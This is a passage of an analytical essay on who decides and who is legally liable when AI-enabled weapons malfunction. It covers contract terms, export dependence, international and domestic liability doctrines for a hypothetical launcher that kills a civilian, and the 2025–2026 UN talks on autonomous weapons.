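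The second argument shows that the company must be able to make someone act, but not that it should decide what they do. The company, which knows what is wrong with the system, could have the right to start the contingency plan, while a military officer, who knows what the system is protecting, keeps the authority to stop and restart it.

In peacetime, stopping a launcher that is in storage or on a training range does almost no harm, so a ministry could authorise the company to lock it immediately and explain afterwards. Because the government would have approved this in advance, the arrangement should satisfy the more sensible reading of the memorandum. The authorisation would end when the launcher left for a war.

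### Contract terms that could work

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements. Those contracts could also include what the memorandum leaves out:

| Term | What it could require |
|---|---|
| Duty to warn | Company calls a named duty officer within four hours of confirming a dangerous fault, even if it doesn't know the cause |
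| Duty to decide | Officer orders a stop, a restriction or continued use within two hours, and records the reason |
| Emergency correction | Government testers accept or reject it within 48 hours |
| Return to an older version | Government can do this alone, at any time |
| Access to logs | Cleared company engineers see the records that bear on a fault |
| Data and code | Government can have someone else repair the system if the company can't or won't |
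| Support in war | Company keeps named engineers available day and night, and gives notice before it withdraws |
| Usage limits | Both sides agree on them before signing, and the company can't add any during an operation |
| Protection for warnings | No warning given in good faith counts towards a "pattern of conduct" |

The times are only examples, and a missile-defence system would need much shorter ones. Deciding what happens if nobody answers within 48 hours is harder. If silence counts as approval, the company can change a weapon without any official having looked at it, but if silence counts as refusal, an overworked office leaves the fault in place. A better default would restrict the system until someone answers. For example, every proposed target could need a second reviewer until an officer signs an order lifting that requirement. The government would have chosen this rule before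 the operation, so the company would not be deciding anything during it.

Giving the company access to logs is difficult because it may have no right to know what the army is doing. But engineers investigating swapped coordinates need the wrong answers, the inputs that produced them and the version number, not the headquarters' reasons for choosing its targets. For Claude Gov, the department could start by showing cleared engineers a sample of the requests that its monitoring program scored as riskiest.

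Rights to code are of little use without the means to exercise them. The army can run a language model if it has the weights, the numbers that training produces. To correct the model, it also needs test sets, suitable training data, computers and people who have done such work before. A company that fears for its trade secrets could deposit the weights, test sets and training data with a trustee, who would release them if the company went bankrupt or withdrew. The ministry should try a small repair with the deposited material once a year, because gaps in it are hard to notice until somebody needs to use it.

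A company must also be free to end the contract, or the government could force it to support uses that neither side foresaw when they signed. The notice period has to give the army time to find a replacement. Trump allowed the Pentagon up to six months to phase out Claude, so a shorter period would probably be unrealistic for a widely used model. Amodei had offered to help with a handover, and a contract can require such help.

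### When the maker and the user are in different countries

Exports add a third party, the government that licenses the sale. The buyer's army may then depend on a foreign company for updates and on a foreign government for permission to receive them. Under American export rules, software and technical help for a weapon generally need government approval, as the weapon itself does. A company that finds a fault in an exported air-defence gun may therefore be legally unable to send the correction it has prepared.

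Foreign companies and governments have both used their control over services and intelligence to limit what a military could do during a war. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, which made it harder for Ukraine to find targets for American weapons it already had.

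That month, some European politicians also worried that Washington could disable their F-35 fighter jets remotely. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that the aircraft has no kill switch. That answer was only partly reassuring, because the jets also depend on American spare parts, software updates and files that help them recognise enemy radars. Without these, an F-35 would still fly but gradually become less useful. Israel negotiated the right to install some of its own systems on its F-35s, but few buyers have that much influence.

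The June memorandum protects only systems that American forces depend on, so it doesn't stop an American company from switching off an ally's system. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, says that the fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon could not have happened this way in Europe. A European ministry that relied on an American model would also have less bargaining power, since it couldn't threaten the company with the Defense Production Act.

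Before it signs, a buyer can still ask the exporting government to approve safety warnings and emergency corrections in advance, so that a licence application doesn't delay them. It can ask the company to send each warning to both governments at the same time. It can also ask that its own officers have the authority to stop and restart the system, and that it receive an approved version that keeps working without contact with the company or the exporting state. A seller that refuses to supply that version keeps leverage over the buyer.

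Users also need to warn the company. Israeli users reported the Patriot's clock problem, probably because they ran their batteries and studied the results in ways the Americans had not. An exported system is used in different weather and terrain and against different enemies, so a foreign crew may well be the first to see a fault. The crew will report it sooner if it doesn't have to reveal its targets and positions. The contract should therefore let the buyer remove those details before sending the records, and require the company to tell every other country that uses the same version about the fault.

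## Who answers in law when the planning was inadequate?

If poor planning leads a weapon to kill the wrong person, the victim's family, a prosecutor or another government may try to hold somebody liable, and each would have to prove something different. The launcher in the mountain pass is a useful example because nobody involved meant any harm, but several people had planned badly. It killed a snowplough driver on ground where the service had never tested it, after an update by engineers who had noticed a problem with ploughs and told nobody. We assume that the driver was a foreign civilian, that the army was at war in his country, and that a private company developed the launcher.

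### The state

A state is responsible under international law if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The soldiers' conduct is easy to attribute to the state, because a party to a war is responsible for everything its armed forces do. The driver's government wouldn't have to identify who was at fault. But a private company's conduct normally counts as the state's only if the state directed it or gave the company public powers. The engineers' silence therefore probably isn't attributable to the state, so the driver's government would have to concentrate on what the army failed to check.

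Proving a breach is harder, because lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the rule against attacking civilians. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI study, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) expect unpredictable weapons to make such disputes worse, because it is often unclear whether an unintended incident amounts to a breach. Foreseeability matters because a mistake is hard to call reasonable if the army could easily have avoided it.

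A July 2025 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights suggests how a court might reason. It held Russia responsible for the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. The judges thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but found no sign that anyone had taken measures to identify the target accurately. They didn't need to decide exactly who had fired. On this reasoning, a court would probably fault the army in the pass for relying on a label that nobody had tested in snow.

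Winning such a case doesn't guarantee payment. Russia dismissed the ruling, and international courts can usually hear a case only if the state concerned has accepted their jurisdiction. Governments more often settle. In 1996 the United States, without admitting liability, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down.

### Feasible precautions

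The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. "Feasible" roughly means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances.

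This route comes closest to a legal duty to anticipate. The commander could have called the service and asked whether anyone had tested the launcher in snow. That call was feasible if she had a day to prepare, but perhaps not if enemy vehicles were minutes from the pass. Failing to ask about ploughs in particular probably isn't a breach.

The wording fits the commander and her staff much better than the official who approved the launcher a year earlier or the engineer who updated it on Monday. One can argue that the official takes part in planning every later attack by deciding which weapons and test results will be available. But Bo and colleagues found that states disagree about what the rules require from people at each stage, so relying on that argument is risky.

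A state can end up paying for an error made early in planning, such as a faulty database, even when prosecutors have nobody to charge. This happened after an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three people. American intelligence officials had wrongly placed a Yugoslav arms agency at the embassy's address. A committee advising the United Nations war crimes prosecutor thought the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to charge senior leaders who had received wrong information from another agency. The United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured.

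Failing to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself, as Bo and colleagues point out. A prosecutor needs something more.

### Commanders and their subordinates

A military commander can be guilty of crimes she neither ordered nor committed. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a prosecutor has to prove roughly three things:

1. Forces under her effective control committed a crime.
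2. She knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to.
3. She failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent it, punish it or report it.

The case against the launcher's commander under command responsibility fails because no subordinate committed a crime. A crime requires a guilty state of mind, which the launcher doesn't have, and the operator believed she was watching an armoured vehicle. Calling the launcher a subordinate wouldn't help, because the doctrine assumes subordinates who can understand an order, fear punishment and stand trial, and a commander can't discipline a machine or refer it to the military police.

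A commander's liability can depend on the exact standard of knowledge. In 2001 the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a commander "had reason to know" of crimes only if she had information that put her on notice, and that neglecting to seek information wasn't enough. ICC judges later read "should have known" as including an active duty for commanders to find out what their troops are doing. A similar duty to find out what their machines might do would be very useful, but the existing duty concerns crimes by people.

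Domestic military law may be more promising. American service members can be charged with dereliction of duty if they negligently fail to perform a duty they reasonably should have known about. If the launcher's rules required a commander to confirm test conditions before moving it to new terrain, failing to do so could be an offence even if nobody died. Without such a written rule, a prosecutor would struggle to identify which duty the commander had neglected. A service that writes a good contingency plan therefore also creates duties that its own courts can enforce.

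### Intent and recklessness

For most crimes, the ICC requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events", which the court's judges have interpreted to mean close to certain. The operator in the pass meant to destroy an armoured vehicle, so she didn't intentionally attack a civilian.

Armed forces reason in much the same way. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building the Taliban had seized, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime. The general in charge said the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

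Some courts accept recklessness as enough to convict, meaning that a person sees a real risk and takes it anyway. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied that standard when it convicted people of wilfully attacking civilians. Bo and colleagues say that autonomous weapons reopen the dispute over recklessness, because users often know that some attacks will go wrong without knowing which.

Suppose testers had told the commander that one in ten of the launcher's targets in snow would be civilian vehicles, and she ordered it to fire at 100 targets. She couldn't be nearly certain that any particular target would be a civilian vehicle, but the chance that at least one would be is 1 − 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or 99.997%. A prosecutor could argue that she knew she would kill civilians in the ordinary course of events. Her lawyer would answer that the crime concerns whom an attack is directed at, and that every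 attack had a military purpose. The prosecutor would have a much better chance of convicting her under a recklessness standard.

A commander who received the test results is more at risk of prosecution than one who never asked for them. A court can partly correct this by treating a deliberate choice not to ask as recklessness, but a commander who was merely careless would still escape liability.

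### Can a court reach the programmers?

Public debate has focused on users because programmers seem too remote from the harm. After the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors dropped the investigation of Uber and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Bo's chapter *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (Cambridge University Press) examines when a court could hold the programmer of a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon directly responsible for a crime.

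The central difficulty is causation, because a death can occur months after the code was written, with many other people's decisions in between. Bo proposes a two-part threshold. The programmer must have been able to understand and foresee the risk, and the risk that led to the harm must fall within the programmer's "functional obligations", roughly what it was their job to control.

The engineers behind the launcher's update meet much of the first part, because they saw the program confuse ploughs with armour. They would reply that they expected farmland, so they couldn't foresee snowploughs. The second part depends on what their job included. If the contract required them to report every change in how the program labelled vehicles, they failed to do their job when they kept quiet about this one. If it only required them to make the program recognise the enemy's new trucks, they could say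 that deciding where to use the launcher was the army's job. The contract's wording might therefore affect criminal liability as well as payment.

Bo gives mistakes in training data as an example of a risk outside the programmer's control. If someone else labelled the pictures wrongly, the programmer arguably couldn't have foreseen what the car would do. This seems too generous to the programmer of a weapon. An engineer can check a random sample of labels in a morning, and if 3% are wrong, a sample of 200 has a 99.8% chance of including at least one wrong label, which is enough to show that the data are unreliable.

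Bo also considers different crimes for the two machines: national offences such as negligent homicide for the car, and war crimes for the weapon. Carelessness may be enough for the national offences, while war crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness. A programmer could therefore face a stricter standard for a car than for a missile launcher, even though only the launcher is designed to hurt people. Prosecutors could avoid this by charging the weapon's programmer with a national offence, if their courts have jurisdiction over a death abroad and the law of war doesn't displace the charge.

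Even then, "programmer" is a simplification, as Bo acknowledges. Data labellers, component makers and software engineers all contribute, and a prosecutor must show what one of them did.

### The American contractor defence

Even if no one can be sent to prison, a victim's family may want compensation from the company. In the United States, military contractors have a powerful defence, which the Supreme Court established by five votes to four in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut.

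The majority reasoned that the government has to be free to choose military designs, and that contractors would pass the cost of lawsuits on to it. A contractor therefore isn't liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications. A buyer who takes a stock helicopter that happens to have an outward-opening hatch hasn't made a decision about the hatch. Similarly, a service that orders a program with "95% accuracy" has decided nothing about ploughs, so the launcher's developer might fail this condition.
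2. The equipment conformed to those specifications. If the service approved one false match per thousand looks, a program with that error rate conforms even when one of the errors kills somebody.
3. The contractor warned the government about dangers that the contractor knew and the government didn't.

The launcher's developer would fail the third condition. If its engineers had never tested ploughs, the company could have kept its defence.

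The court added the warning condition because contractors would otherwise have a reason to hide risks. But the condition covers only known dangers, and American courts have generally taken this to mean dangers the contractor actually knew about, so the defence does little to encourage a search for unknown ones. Suppose an update has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would lead to a $20 million judgment, and a $500,000 test would certainly find it. Without the defence, skipping the test costs the company $2 million on average, so it pays for the test. With the defence, the company owes nothing whether it tests and warns of the fault or skips the test and remains unaware of it, but testing costs it $500,000.

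Reputation, future orders and ordinary decency still give companies reasons to test. The service can add another by making the tests part of the specifications, so that a company that skipped them would fail the defence's second condition. This is probably the simplest way for a buyer to make the defence reward testing.

A court may reject a foreign civilian's claim without considering the contractor defence. After the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, relatives of some of the passengers sued the American government and the makers of the ship's combat system. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected both claims, holding that in authorised wartime action nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people at whom the force is directed. The defence matters more to American soldiers and their families, who generally can't sue the government over injuries connected with service and often can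 sue only the manufacturer.

### The same death under German law

Germany applies European product-liability rules, which can make a manufacturer liable for a defective product without proof of negligence. A revised European Union directive explicitly includes software and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It contains no general exemption for military products, although a court might hesitate to apply it to a weapon used in combat.

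Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability for an unknown danger by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. What the company itself knew doesn't matter. Leaving ploughs out of its tests wouldn't give the launcher's developer this defence, since testing with a set of plough pictures would have revealed the problem. European law therefore gives companies a better reason to look for unknown dangers than *Boyle* does. It also lets a court order the company to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

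Suing the German state is much harder. On 4 September 2009 a German colonel near Kunduz called in an American airstrike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had captured. The strike killed perhaps 100 people, many of them civilians. German prosecutors closed their investigation because the colonel had believed that only insurgents were present. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice held that the ordinary law on officials' liability doesn't cover foreigners harmed in the army's combat missions abroad. The Constitutional Court questioned that reasoning in 2020 but let the result stand. Germany had voluntarily paid each affected family $5,000.

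The snowplough driver's family might thus have a claim against the company in Germany but none against the army that fired, which is odd because the army chose the pass.

### Paying without fault

To overcome these obstacles, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in a 2016 article on autonomous weapons that states be strictly liable for "war torts". They would have to pay for serious violations of the law of war whether or not anyone was at fault. She argued that an autonomous weapon could do something that would be a war crime if a person did it intentionally, yet leave nobody guilty. Her *War Torts* (2022) extends the proposal to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks.

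A 1972 treaty on spacecraft provides a precedent. It makes a state that launches a satellite absolutely liable for damage the satellite causes on the ground. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million.

Liability without fault gives a state more reason to search for dangers, because it must pay even for harm from those it didn't know about. If an army flies 10,000 drones and expects two wrongful attacks, with compensation of $1 million each, it would expect to pay $2 million. A $500,000 test that halved the number of wrongful attacks would save $1 million in compensation. The army would also have a reason to demand better information from its developers.

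There are good objections to this proposal. If only autonomous weapons carried this liability, an army might choose less accurate artillery to avoid paying. Crootof's later version fixes that by covering every weapon, but states at war are unlikely to accept the cost. A rich state could also treat compensation as a fee for carelessness, especially if it put a low value on foreign lives. Somebody would also have to decide claims, which would arise constantly in war, unlike the rare claims over satellites. No state has adopted the proposal, so for now it is mainly useful as a standard for judging the existing routes.

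### What the records decide

The table compares the routes for the death in the pass, first with complete records and then with none beyond the wreckage.

| Route | What someone must prove | With complete records | Without records |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The army's conduct broke a rule | Strong, because nobody had tested the launcher in snow | Possible, since missile fragments may show who fired |
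| Command responsibility | A subordinate committed a crime | Fails for want of a crime | Fails for the same reason |
| War crime by the operator | Intent, or recklessness in some courts | Fails for want of intent | Fails for the same reason |
| Commander's dereliction of duty | She neglected a duty she should have known about | Depends on the launcher's written rules | Probably fails |
| Crime by a programmer | The risk was foreseeable and part of the job | Arguable where negligence is enough | Fails, because nobody can show what the engineers saw |
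| Claim against an American contractor | A design defect, and a gap in the defence | The defence fails, but the rule on combat probably blocks the claim | The family can't show that the company knew |
| State liability without fault | The weapon harmed a civilian | Would succeed | Would succeed if the family can identify the weapon |

Better records can't make a case succeed if it requires proof of intent and nobody had that intent. They matter most for claims based on neglect, which are also the claims under which people can be punished for bad planning.

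Bo and colleagues write that investigators may be unable to explain why a program chose a target, but that digital logs could help them trace what it did and who was involved in the decision. They recommend that states identify technical features that make it harder to trace responsibility to people, and tell one another how they investigate harmful incidents.

The launcher's log would show the label, its confidence and the eight seconds, but not that an engineer had noticed the ploughs or that a tester had asked for mountain trials and received no money for them. To find that out, investigators would need e-mails, test plans, approval papers and earlier versions of the program. Most of those belong to the developer or the ministry, so a service that preserves only the unit's data will make the operator's conduct look more important than it was.

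Punishing people conflicts with learning from them. The US Air Force handles this by running two inquiries after serious aircraft accidents. Safety investigators can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements for discipline or lawsuits, while a separate board gathers evidence that can become public. The same arrangement would suit autonomous weapons if companies' engineers could talk to the safety investigators and had to preserve documents for the board.

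### What governments have promised about failures

In 2019 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, endorsed 11 non-binding principles on autonomous weapons. Under two of them, people must retain responsibility because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states must ensure accountability for "developing, deploying, and using" such weapons. Another calls for risk assessment and mitigation during design, development, testing and deployment. None of the 11 explains what a state should do once a weapon misbehaves.

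Under the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, endorsing states should have safeguards to detect and avoid unintended consequences. They should also be able to respond, for example by "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" that show unintended behaviour. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China haven't. It isn't binding, and it doesn't specify who decides to deactivate a system or what happens next.

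The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain have lost support as their texts have become more detailed. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China backed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a blueprint that included safeguards against malfunctions, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

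### The Geneva text

The Convention's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, has come closest to writing rules. Its *Rolling text* (2025) would have prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It would also have required states to limit the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself, ensure that people can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself, and investigate incidents that may involve violations. Designers and developers would have had to take the prohibitions into account, but every listed measure was a task for states.

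Negotiators then removed and later restored some of the most useful language. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* notes that some participants complained in January 2026 that earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, but it was back by July. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep the wording and linked these requirements to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. That link seems right, because a commander can't limit the effects of a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict.

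The wording was dropped in the final week. The text that the group adopted in September doesn't refer to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, or design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States. The chair had already deleted a paragraph that covered manufacturing because delegations couldn't agree on whether it should say "shall" or "should", as the United Nations' transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

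The September text therefore gives developers no duty of their own, but it keeps a requirement for human judgement and control. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair also described measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. A state would find it hard to meet that requirement without the developer's test results. But Turkey stated its view that nothing in the text requires anyone to share source code or training data, according to another United Nations transcript. The state would have to get the information through purchase contracts. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes that the text is not binding.

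The Convention's Review Conference discussed the matter in November. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed to start negotiating rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). By September, 70 of the Convention's 128 members had supported negotiations, but the Convention works by consensus, so a majority wasn't enough. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and the conference settled on "develop".

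The two-year mandate of 21 November requires an expert group to work by consensus and lets it recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, according to A News.

Russia led the opposition to a binding treaty, according to the Guardian, as relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*. The United States was also reluctant to accept one, though diplomats said its delegates sought a compromise while Russia's obstructed the talks. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) adds Israel to the opponents. More than 100 states wanted new law. Antena 3 lists China, Iran, Ukraine and European states generally among those open to a protocol, but also says Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement.

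Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. If it keeps to that position, the next two years may well produce another voluntary text. States that want more could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. That agreement requires each member to penalise people under its jurisdiction who do what the treaty prohibits. A treaty on autonomous weapons could use the same method to give developers duties, such as testing every update and reporting dangerous faults, but it wouldn't bind companies in the military powers that stayed out.
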